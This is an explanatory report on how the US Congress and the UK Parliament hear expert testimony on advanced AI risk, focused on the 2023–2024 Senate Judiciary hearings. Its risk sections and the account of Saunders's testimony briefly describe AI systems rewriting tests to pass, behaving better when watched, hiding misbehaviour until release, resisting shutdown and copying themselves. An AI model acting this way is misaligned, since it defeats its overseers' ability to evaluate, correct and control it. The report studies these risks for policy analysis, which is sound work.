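# How Legislatures Respond to Expert Testimony on Advanced AI Risks

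## How legislatures hear experts, and what the experts warn of

Expert testimony is evidence that people with special knowledge of a subject give to a legislature, usually in public and in answer to members' questions. Legislators rely on it because they vote on far more subjects than they can master. Since 2023, AI developers and researchers have used it to warn that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could escape human control or help someone cause mass harm. Some of these witnesses expect this within a few years.

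Experts have warned the US Congress, the California legislature, the New York City Council and both Houses of the UK Parliament about the risks of advanced AI. In eight cases between 2023 and 2026, lawmakers heard much the same warnings but responded differently, partly because the rules of their hearings differed.

### Testimony in the US Congress

In Congress, members and staff propose witnesses, but the committee chair decides who testifies, according to *How Are Politicians Informed?*, a study of congressional witnesses by Ban, Park and You. House rules entitle the minority party to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. Under some committees' rules, a single minority witness satisfies that right, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025).

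Witnesses submit a written statement, normally at least a day ahead in the Senate, and then summarise it aloud. Those who appear before a House committee in a private capacity must also disclose related federal grants and foreign payments from the past 36 months, and any post as director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject.

Members then question the witnesses in short turns. In the House, each member gets five minutes, and the parties usually alternate in order of seniority. A member who puts one question to a panel of four leaves each witness about a minute to answer. The Senate sets no limit for the whole chamber, but several of its committees have adopted one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) notes. Staff often draft the questions. Senators also send written questions afterwards, so a careful technical answer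 may appear in the printed record but not in the televised exchange.

Most Senate committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation. Oaths are more common at investigative and confirmation hearings. Most witnesses come willingly, but a committee can subpoena those who do not, legally ordering them to testify or hand over documents.

A committee does not have to act on what it hears. It can hold further hearings, write to companies, open an investigation or take up a bill. A majority of the committee must be present to send a bill to the full House. The bill must then pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature.

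### Oral evidence at Westminster

In Britain, spoken testimony is called oral evidence. Witnesses give most of it to select committees, small cross-party groups of MPs or peers who examine a subject or a government department. Joint committees include members of both Houses. A committee usually opens an inquiry with a public call for written evidence, then invites a few people to appear. Members have no five-minute limit on their questions. They tend to divide the topics beforehand, and one member can ask a witness several follow-up questions, which allows more time for technical points than in Washington.

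Select committees have less power over legislation than their American counterparts, and they do not send bills to the floor. They publish a report with recommendations, and by convention the government replies within about two months.

Their power over witnesses is also weaker than it sounds. The *Osmotherly Rules* (2014), the government's guidance for officials who give evidence, describe a power to "send for persons, papers and records". Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* explains that if someone refuses a formal order, the committee has to ask the House itself to order attendance. The political strategist Dominic Cummings declined an invitation to an inquiry into "fake news" and then ignored a formal order, as the blog post *Will they come when you do call for them?* recounts. The Commons found him in contempt in 2019 but only admonished him. Mark Zuckerberg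 of Facebook turned down the same inquiry, and committees cannot compel people who stay abroad. This matters for AI because most of the leading Western developers have their headquarters in California.

### What research on hearings has found

Chairs choose the witnesses, and some groups of witnesses use more analytical language than others. Ban and colleagues recorded the affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials made up a quarter of them, corporations just under 9%, and think tanks and universities together a little over 8%. They then used House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 to measure what share of each witness's words came from a list of terms typical of analysis. Officials and researchers scored highest, and religious groups and unaffiliated citizens scored lowest. The gap is modest. In testimony of average length (1,923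 words), an official uses about 32 more of these terms than a citizen does. The measure also doesn't show whether the analysis is good.

The mix of witnesses also shifts with the stage of a bill and with party control. Committees invite more researchers, officials and corporations when no bill is under consideration, and more unions, trade associations and membership groups once there is one. When the House majority and the president belong to different parties, the share of officials falls by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rises by two points, about a fifth of its usual level. In a working paper on academics at hearings, Dye predicts that their share of expert witnesses is larger when an issue is new and shrinks as it matures. Both the bill-stage pattern and Dye's prediction suggest that early AI hearings would feature more professors than later ones.

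Congress's Office of Technology Assessment studied emerging technologies for committees from 1972 until 1995, when a new Republican majority in the House cut off its funding. In the two House committees that had relied on the office most, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities then fell, relative to other committees, by at least 24% of its earlier level. The committees no longer had the help of staff who knew the field well enough to find the right scientists.

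Members also use hearings to grandstand. For *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park gave online workers pairs of passages from a sample of 3,000 and asked which was closer to grandstanding, meaning praising or denouncing someone, taking a position on policy, or asking a question meant to embarrass a witness. She trained a statistical model on 30,000 such comparisons and used it to score about a million statements by members at 12,820 House hearings from 0 to 100. The same member scores 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority when different parties control the House and the White House, and 1.3 points higher when one party controls both. These effects are small compared with the standard deviation of 4.3 points. Statements by chairs score more than four points lower than other members' statements.

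Park's definition of grandstanding is broad enough that a member who declares that AI companies need a licence, and then asks a good question about testing, would still score for the declaration. Even so, later work suggests that AI hearings are likely to attract grandstanding. *Grandstanding in Congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) reports more of it at hearings on problems than at hearings on solutions or their implementation, and suggests that media coverage encourages it. A hearing on whether AI might escape control is about a problem and tends to draw reporters. In *Scientists in Congress*, Ban, Park and You found that members of both parties also grandstand more when the witnesses are researchers, and that Republicans score higher than Democrats, especially towards university scholars. Voters may reward grandstanding. Park tested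 this in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (2023), and Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021) quotes her finding that a member who grandstands more than in the previous Congress tends to gain vote share.

It is harder to establish whether testimony changes minds. In 2012, interviewers telephoned 862 US state legislators and asked how testimony affected their decisions. *Hearing from all sides* (Moreland-Russell, Barbero and colleagues, 2015) classed 81% of the answers as describing at least some influence, but only 6% of legislators said that testimony changes their vote. More often, it made them aware of an issue or prompted them to study it. Some admitted using testimony to support a position they already held. Because the legislators were judging their own open-mindedness, the 81% figure probably overstates the influence of testimony.

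Experiments avoid that problem, though they test things close to testimony, not hearings themselves. Nyhan (2010), in *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, surveyed members of the public and told some of them that a statement came from testimony before Congress or a court. The label rarely made a significant difference. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, studied lawmakers. A staff member in a state legislature gave them private briefings on randomly chosen bills about veterans, and cosponsorship rose 60% above its usual rate. For one bill, the briefing pointed out a drafting flaw, and support fell. The briefings moved only legislators who already leaned towards a bill. However, Zelizer (2022), in *Limits of Lobbying*, describes two other studies in which expertise alone did not reliably change what legislators did. In one of them,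 lobbyists swayed legislators' positions through their staff only after taking the staff to dinner.

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails carried expert information, some told a story and some only described the organisation. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the plain description and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show which worked better. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition. Engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for and attending a webinar, so the experiment doesn't show whether the emails affected votes.

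### What the experts warn of

The first warning concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. This can happen without anyone meaning harm, because developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, and the measure only approximates what they want. A system rewarded when software passes a set of tests may learn to rewrite the tests. This kind of flaw is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot. But an AI agent, which carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction, may have access to accounts, files and other computers, so the same flaw can lead it to take actions that nobody approved.

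Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The usual argument that this could happen starts from misalignment. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps its resources and avoids interference, so a capable system might resist correction even if no one designed it to preserve itself. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The argument assumes that the system has goals stable enough to plan around and can outmanoeuvre the people and security measures in its way. Sceptics dispute one or the other of these assumptions. Superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, would have the necessary ability almost by definition, so many who fear loss of control want to stop anyone from building it.

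Automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems. It mainly affects timing. If each generation of models helps build a better one, AI could advance faster than evaluators, let alone legislatures, can work. How much progress speeds up depends on bottlenecks, since experiments still take computing power and time even when ideas for them come quickly.

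An AI system can help a user build a pathogen or break into a hospital's network without being misaligned, because it is doing what the user asks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) separates this deliberate misuse from the category of dangerous capabilities, such as deception or a system's ability to spread copies of itself, which could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The distinction matters for policy because limits on who may use a model address misuse but do little about a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

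Developers and outside bodies look for these risks before release by running evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. A clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one. Testers can try only a small part of the situations a model will meet, and they may miss an ability that a determined user later finds with better instructions or extra tools. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere, and realistic tests become harder to build as models become more capable. When a company gives the model new tools or longer tasks after release, the old results no longer describe the system in use.

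### How far experts agree

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The panel estimated that, if governments and companies carried on as before, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers or states.

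"Catastrophic" here included more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, and civilisation-scale damage to democracy. A cyberattack could qualify on financial losses alone. The figures are therefore a much weaker guide to the risk of human extinction than they may seem, and participants in a forecasting tournament that the same study cites put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3% this century. The panel also worried about much more than rogue machines. Even with practical safeguards in place, it gave five risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe, one of which was inequality and unemployment.

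Experts agree less about how these risks would arise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who work or publish in AI. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate such risks. About half (51%) expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, while 35% believed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field finds that respondents fall into two clusters, those who see AI as a tool that people control and those who see it as an agent that people may not control. The first group knew less of the safety literature, and 63% of the whole sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with standard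 machine-learning concepts.

Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied, so the percentages are rough, and he warns that surveys about AI go out of date quickly. Even so, the split means that a committee can find a well-qualified witness for either view, and the chair's choice may decide which one members hear. A lawmaker who cites "the experts" for the claim that AI deserves concern also has better support than one who cites them for a particular route to disaster.

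### Sorting what members ask

For each of the eight cases, the report covers who testified, what they claimed, what members asked, and what the legislature did next. But a hearing may have had little influence on the bill that followed it, because sponsors often write the bill first and call the hearing to promote it.

Members' questions fall into six types. The examples in the table are invented.

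| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical mechanism | How could a model come to act against its instructions? |
| Likelihood and timing | How probable is this, and by what year? |
| Company conduct | What did your firm know when it released the model? |
| Legal liability | Who pays if the model causes harm? |
| Foreign competition | Would this rule hand the lead to China? |
| Present harms | What will happen to jobs in my district, or to pensioners whom fraudsters call with a cloned voice? |

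Counts by type come only from full transcripts, since clips and news reports favour the sharpest exchanges.

The types help to show reframing, in which a lawmaker restates a technical warning as a problem the legislature already knows. For example, a witness describes loss of control, and the member asks about layoffs. Sometimes this is a failure to listen, but the experts in the Delphi study themselves ranked unemployment among the most serious risks. Reframing also lets legislators use tools they already have. They don't have to settle whether misalignment is likely to write a rule of strict liability, which assigns legal responsibility for harm without proof of intent or carelessness. But reframing tends to leave out harms that are too large for a lawsuit to repair or that occur before a company has sold anything.

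### Focusing events

Reframing affects how legislators understand a warning, but it does not explain why they act on one in a particular year after ignoring it in others. To explain the timing, political scientists often look to focusing events, which are sudden, visible incidents that move an issue up the political agenda. John Kingdon popularized the idea in the 1980s. He argued that problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop largely separately, and that policy changes when someone manages to join them during a brief opening. A disaster can create that opening, but legislators still need a proposal to adopt.

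The *Exxon Valdez* spill is a standard example. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s without passing a comprehensive law. In March 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, and television showed dying seabirds for weeks. The Oil Pollution Act, which became law in August 1990, raised the limits on shippers' liability and required double hulls on new tankers. Much of the thinking behind the act was years old, but opposing it had become too politically damaging.

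The theory is prone to hindsight bias, since it is easy to call an incident a focusing event once a law has passed. Thomas Birkland, who studied oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents in the 1990s, tried to avoid this by defining focusing events by their own features. They are sudden and rare, they cause harm or suggest that greater harm could follow, and the public learns of them at about the same time as policymakers. He then examined congressional testimony to see whether attention had shifted. The effects varied with who was ready to use the event. An organised community of scientists was pressing for earthquake policy, while no comparable group existed for hurricanes.

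Most warnings about advanced AI describe harms that had not happened when the witnesses spoke. If this theory is right, legislators will pay attention to such testimony and prepare proposals, but pass little legislation until something visible goes wrong. The Hugging Face incident, which came up at the Senate's September 2026 hearing on rogue AI agents, is a chance to test this prediction.

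## The US Senate Judiciary hearings of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024 the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held a series of hearings called "Oversight of AI". The sixth took place in September 2024, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Both were former state attorneys general, and they repeatedly asked how the public could hold AI companies to account.

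Three of the hearings, in May 2023, July 2023 and September 2024, dealt directly with the dangers of advanced AI. The subcommittee put its witnesses under oath. In 2023 it gave each senator seven minutes a round, and Blumenthal allowed extra rounds, which left more time than usual for technical questions.

### May 2023: extinction or unemployment

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified six months after his company released the chatbot ChatGPT. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising current AI methods. Blumenthal opened by playing a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, read by software that cloned his voice.

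Altman asked Congress to regulate "increasingly powerful models" but described the danger only in general terms until senators pressed him. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that he then spoke of models that could copy themselves and escape from their developer's computers, help create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs. He was vague about dates. He told one senator that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, might take "a long time", but later said that much more capable systems were perhaps not very far away.

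Marcus talked mostly about existing chatbots, which he called unreliable. One had invented a sexual harassment allegation against a law professor and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. He guessed that AGI might be 50 years away, and said that AI able to improve itself substantially could arrive in two years or in 20. Montgomery called AI a tool that humans still controlled. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than the underlying technology.

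Blumenthal said in his opening remarks that the loss of millions of jobs was "perhaps the biggest nightmare". In his first round of questions, he quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested to Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He called that effect his own biggest nightmare and asked what Altman's was.

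Altman answered only the part of Blumenthal's question about jobs. He said he expected AI to affect jobs significantly, in ways nobody could predict in detail, but that jobs would eventually be better. He described GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature". He did not explain the sentence Blumenthal had quoted or say what his nightmare was. CNN (2023) reported the answer as a comment on employment. When Montgomery's turn came, she checked that the question was about jobs and described IBM's training courses.

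Marcus also answered on jobs and, unlike Altman, doubted that new ones would replace the old as they had in the past. He then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Invited by Blumenthal to respond, Altman said his worst fear was that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He still did not mention extinction or explain how the harm would happen. Blumenthal thanked the two companies for setting an example and gave the floor to Hawley, who asked about elections.

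This is a clear case of reframing, but the senator was not solely responsible. Blumenthal had offered his interpretation as a guess and asked an open question. Altman had two chances to say what he had meant and gave a general answer on the second. A chief executive has obvious reasons not to explain to a Senate committee how his own product might cause human extinction. Marcus's intervention did have some effect. Blumenthal himself spoke of extinction at the next hearing, although he listed job losses beside it as "one of potentially the worst nightmares". In September 2024 he again recalled Altman's worst fear, this time describing it as significant harm to the world.

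John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closer to the technical warning. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and independent audits. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs before wide release, an agency that could recall products afterwards, and money for safety research. Kennedy asked Altman to send details of the tests. He then asked Altman whether he would like to run the agency and how much he earned.

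Near the end, Marcus remarked that the participants had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks". Altman thought the subcommittee was right to spend most of its time on current risks, but he wanted it to discuss later ones too. Hawley closed by listing the dangers he saw, including lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulation and damaged elections, and asked whether he had missed anything.

### July 2023: dates and countermeasures

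The July panel's testimony was harder for the subcommittee to misunderstand. Dario Amodei, formerly of OpenAI and now head of its rival Anthropic, grouped the risks by how soon he expected them, in testimony that appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He said that bias, misinformation and loss of privacy were already present, that misuse of AI in biology was the medium-term danger, and that truly autonomous models that might threaten humanity were a longer-term risk.

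Amodei's main evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google. The study found that the models of the time could supply some of this knowledge, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from that, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two to three years, allowing many more people to attempt a large attack. He later told Hawley to plan for 2025 or 2026. He thought autonomous models might follow soon after. The forecast depended on the trend continuing, and the experts had tested only one part of what an attacker would need to do.

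Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor whose research helped create modern AI, said that he and other leading researchers now believed AI could reach human-level intelligence within a few years or decades, rather than the decades or centuries they had previously expected. The possibility that it could happen within five years worried him most, because preparing for it would take longer than that. He estimated that good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of about 100. Because some risk would remain, he also wanted several countries to fund secure, non-profit laboratories to develop defences.

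Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated misalignment with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and regretted it. He said that social media algorithms trained to maximise clicks had learned to manipulate their users, and that developers of large language models do not know what objectives their systems have learned. He proposed a kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself, and forced removal from the market for systems that break the rules. He argued that the threat of removal would give companies a commercial reason to understand their own products.

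Blumenthal clearly knew some of this before the hearing. His opening statement mentioned AI that resists being turned off, and he wanted a new agency to write rules and fund research on countermeasures. But his first question was about the 2024 election because, he said, nothing was better at focusing Congress's attention. Senators can exaggerate expert warnings as well as water them down, and Blumenthal overstated what he had heard when he turned to superhuman AI in the second round, saying, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away". Bengio replied that it could well take a couple of decades.

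Thirteen senators asked questions in May. Five attended in July, and four of them asked the questions in the table below. Sorting the questions into types takes some judgement, and a senator can appear under more than one type.

| Type | May 2023 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical mechanism | Coons, on training models with written principles | Blumenthal, on shutdown, testing and countermeasures |
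| Likelihood and timing | Blumenthal, on self-aware and self-improving AI | Blumenthal, on superhuman AI, mostly as a statement |
| Company conduct | Blackburn, Padilla, Ossoff, Booker and others, on subjects from training data to children | Hawley, on Google's stake in Anthropic and on data workers in Kenya |
| Legal liability | Durbin, Graham and Hawley | Blumenthal, on private lawsuits |
| Foreign competition | Graham and Coons, on China | Hawley, on chips and Taiwan; Blumenthal, on rival states |
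| Present harms | Eight senators, most often on elections and privacy | All four senators |

Many other questions were about the rules Congress should write, and these fit none of the types. The two hearings differed most in the first row. In July, Blumenthal asked whether the law should require "safety brakes", whether companies should have to report dangerous incidents, and how expert a model's testers need to be. Amodei answered that tests would sometimes pass a dangerous model, so regulators needed both a check before release and a way to recall models afterwards. He added that the rules had to change as the science of testing improved.

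Hawley took up a different part of Amodei's testimony, his recommendation to secure the AI supply chain, meaning chips, the machines that make them and the finished models that someone might steal. Hawley asked whether to ban components made in China. Amodei said he knew little about that and was more worried about American technology ending up in the wrong hands. Hawley then asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei connected this question to his technical warning, pointing out that moving chip production to America might take five to seven years, while he expected the dangerous applications in two or three.

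Accounts of the hearing differed widely. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, began its summary with election security. Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), highlighted Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a regular topic, expressed surprise at how much of the session concerned threats to human existence.

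### Licences, an agency and a pause

Several senators welcomed the idea of a licensing agency in May. Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, which requires a licence, and wanted an agency that could revoke licences. When Montgomery said that existing regulators could do much of the work, Graham replied, "So IBM says we don't need an agency. Interesting." Cory Booker and Peter Welch, both Democrats, also backed a new agency.

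Graham and Altman agreed on less than it seemed. Graham was thinking of consumer products, such as a faulty ladder. Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that current models did not need a licensing scheme and that he wanted one for models approaching AGI. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked where the line should fall, Altman said the easiest test would be the amount of computing used to train a model, but he preferred a list of dangerous abilities, which would be more accurate but harder to write. He later opposed requiring government approval before release.

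Hawley objected that regulators usually end up serving the industries they regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Altman seemed puzzled, since people could already sue his company. Marcus thought lawsuits were too slow and existing law had too many gaps, especially for mass-produced misinformation. Blumenthal warned the witnesses that if an agency lacked money and scientists, "you guys will run circles around 'em". By July he had decided that Congress should still create an agency, as Altman had proposed. He also wanted to let private citizens sue, as Hawley had suggested, partly as a check on the agency.

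The idea of a pause received much less support. In March 2023 thousands of people had signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hawley asked the May panel whether the signatories were right. Marcus, who had signed the letter, said that he agreed with it in spirit, but that he mainly wanted to delay release to something like 100 million people without outside review. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he thought standards and audits mattered more than a pause of fixed length. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical.

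Booker said that no institution existed to enforce a pause, and that "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race." Blumenthal warned that America's adversaries would carry on. He repeated in July that a pause was not going to happen, and compared AI development to a gold rush without enough law enforcers. The senators thought a pause impossible to enforce or dangerous to attempt alone, objections that an international agreement might in principle answer. Neither argued that a pause would fail to make people safer. Marcus's distinction between pausing research and pausing mass release got little attention, although it would have avoided much of the problem with foreign rivals.

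### The closed forum on doomsday scenarios

While the subcommittee met in public, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, and three other senators held closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. The forum on 6 December 2023 was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". An analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, submitted a sceptical statement to it (Omaar, 2023).

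Omaar set out three ways in which superintelligence might cause a catastrophe. Its makers could accidentally build a misaligned system, malicious people could misuse it, or it could upset the balance between states, for example by making one nuclear power fear that it could no longer retaliate against another. She objected to the language of "God-like AI", which she thought polarised the debate and made it harder to examine such scenarios. She compared the fear to an earlier one, that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The collider did not do this, and stopping physics research to avoid that possibility would have been a mistake.

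The comparison is weaker than it looks because physicists could point to cosmic rays, which have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harming it. Nobody has comparable evidence about machines more capable than people. But Omaar did not base her argument on the comparison. She accepted that policymakers cannot tell which experts are right and therefore have to take the possibility of AGI seriously.

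She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, design tests for it and plan whom to notify if one appeared. Companies would take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it. The proposal's main attraction is that both people who doubt AGI will arrive and people who expect it could support it. But an institute that waits for AGI to appear offers little protection if the system is hard to control from the start or deceptive enough to hide its abilities from the tests.

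### September 2024: insiders against the companies

The subcommittee returned to the subject more than a year later, hearing from four people who had worked inside or alongside the leading companies. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. William Saunders had spent three years at the company researching how to control AI systems before resigning in February 2024. David Evan Harris had worked at Meta, and Margaret Mitchell had worked at Google and was now at the AI company Hugging Face.

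Toner's testimony, which Hendrix (2024) reproduces in *Transcript*, described what people in the industry believe. She said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are seriously trying to build human-level AI, which outsiders often treat as science fiction or marketing. According to Toner, many employees think they might succeed in 10 or 20 years, and some think they might in one to three. Many of the same people think the result could at worst be "literal human extinction". Toner said that she herself did not know how long the world had.

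Saunders thought it plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years. As evidence, he cited OpenAI's newest system, o1, which had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming competition to winning a gold medal. It could also help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Winning a programming medal does not show that a system can do most human jobs, and Saunders acknowledged that significant gaps remained.

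He also gave the kind of technical explanation that Altman had avoided in 2023. He said a capable enough system could find new ways to manipulate the people who reward it during training, or hide its misbehaviour until after release. OpenAI had created a team to solve this problem, but the team's leaders resigned after struggling to get resources, and the team no longer existed. He also said that for long periods hundreds of employees could have bypassed OpenAI's security and stolen its most advanced models.

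Blumenthal's concerns had shifted considerably since he asked about jobs. In his opening statement, he said that AI as intelligent as people would be capable of "deceiving us, manipulating us, and concealing facts from us". He recalled that Altman had sat in his office and assured him that there would be safeguards, and said that companies were now cutting corners. Hawley said that executives with a financial interest had given the subcommittee "rosy predictions", and that the insiders could help to test them.

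This was also a kind of reframing, since it turned an unsolved technical problem into a matter of company conduct, but it lost less than the jobs question had. A Senate subcommittee can investigate whether OpenAI gave its safety team enough resources, and the answer bears directly on loss of control. But this framing leaves out the possibility that a careful company might also fail, which was part of Saunders's point when he said that nobody knows how to keep such systems safe.

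The witnesses' proposals were modest. Toner wanted transparency rules, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, clearer liability, more technical staff in government and more research on measuring AI and making it safe. Saunders supported several of these, including outside testing before and after release. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who attended, reports that the witnesses stressed that it was not too late to influence the technology.

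### Did senators borrow their beliefs from industry?

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, argues that senators had absorbed the industry's view of AI and that this limited the laws they could imagine. She studied 15 hours of recorded testimony from all six hearings. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation, grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, and wrote memos on the beliefs about AI that speakers shared. Her coding drew on Steven Lukes, a political theorist who argued that power can work by shaping what people take their interests to be, and Langdon Winner, a philosopher of technology who argued that early assumptions about a machine can settle how society later governs it.

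She finds three beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up. The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman said OpenAI hoped to help cure cancer one day but that its current systems could not. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Nobody at the hearing explained Russell's estimate that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. The second is that AI is inevitable, so trying to stop or slow it is pointless. The third, which she calls AI nationalism, is that American companies building AI serve the nation's values and that strict regulation would be un-American or help China.

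Her methods section gives a total of 21 witnesses, but her findings describe industry representatives as "ten of sixteen participants". Her appendix supports the total of 21, listing three witnesses at each of the first three hearings and four at each of the others. The industry's share depends on who counts as industry. She labels eight witnesses simply as technology industry, three of whom appeared at the hearing on election deepfakes. The count rises to 11 with Marcus, Bengio and Mitchell, whom she places partly in industry, and to 14 with the former insiders Toner, Saunders and Harris. Even the lowest count, eight, is 38% of the witnesses, about four times the corporate share that Ban and colleagues found in Congress generally, but it does not support her statement that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry".

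The belief in inevitability fits the July hearing best. As Leach points out, Blumenthal dismissed a pause and moved on without asking Bengio or Russell about it, although both had signed the open letter. But she goes too far in saying that he would not consider regulation to limit the companies' power, since he called for licences, an agency and private lawsuits at the same hearing. It is also hard to show that senators got the belief from industry. Leach pairs Booker's remark that nobody can put the genie back in the bottle with a similar one by William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third.

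The other two beliefs fit the July hearing less well. Leach writes that the hearings treated AI's benefits as a universal good, without asking whether a small group might collect most of them. But Hawley raised that question in July, when he was confident that Google, Microsoft and Meta would do well out of AI and much less confident about the American people. He also pressed for a break with China, while Amodei, the industry witness, declined to endorse a ban on Chinese components. Amodei invoked America's lead to argue for strict standards at home, and Russell told Blumenthal that Americans had slightly overstated the threat from China.

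Leach quotes nobody from the September 2024 hearing, where her argument is hardest to support. Hawley treated the industry's promises as claims to check, and Blumenthal said the lesson of social media was "don't trust big tech". Blumenthal still feared that the horse was leaving the barn, which suggests some inevitability, but he concluded that Congress should hurry. In 2023, senators also asked more about present harms than about long-term dangers, although she suggests they ignored present harms. Her argument is stronger on environmental damage, which senators hardly raised. Her quotations show that the beliefs were present at the hearings but not that they dominated, because she does not report how often each belief appears or how many senators held it.

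One of Leach's premises no longer holds. She writes that AI models copy patterns in their training material and, however large they become, never learn or produce knowledge. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. The disproof was new, so the model could not have copied it. This removes much of her reason for treating the predicted benefits as hype and makes the predicted dangers harder to dismiss. Her complaint that senators in 2023 accepted large claims without asking for evidence still stands, because it does not depend on that premise.

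### What became law

The hearings produced one bill early on, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a few weeks before the July 2023 hearing. Section 230 is the 1996 provision that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, and the bill would have denied that protection to generative AI. It addressed harms that both men knew from social media. A person defamed by a chatbot could have used it in a lawsuit, but it would not have required anyone to test a model for self-replication.

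The senators also drew up a broader framework that came closer to the experts' requests. It would have required licences for companies developing high-risk AI, created an independent oversight body, set disclosure rules and made companies liable for harm. Saunders and Harris both praised it in September 2024. It was still a draft then, 16 months after Altman had asked for a licensing agency. Blumenthal hoped it would attract the same support as the Kids Online Safety Act, a social media bill that the Senate had passed by 91 votes to three.

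Neither the bill nor the framework had become law when that Congress ended in January 2025. Harris partly blamed the companies, telling the subcommittee that they called for regulation in public. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* quotes him as saying that their lobbyists nevertheless came "with the goal of killing or hobbling every piece of legislation related to AI". Lobbying can't fully explain the outcome, since the House had not passed the children's bill either, despite its 91 votes in the Senate. Harris also warned that without a federal law, AI developers would face 50 different state laws.

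## California's two frontier AI bills, 2024 and 2025

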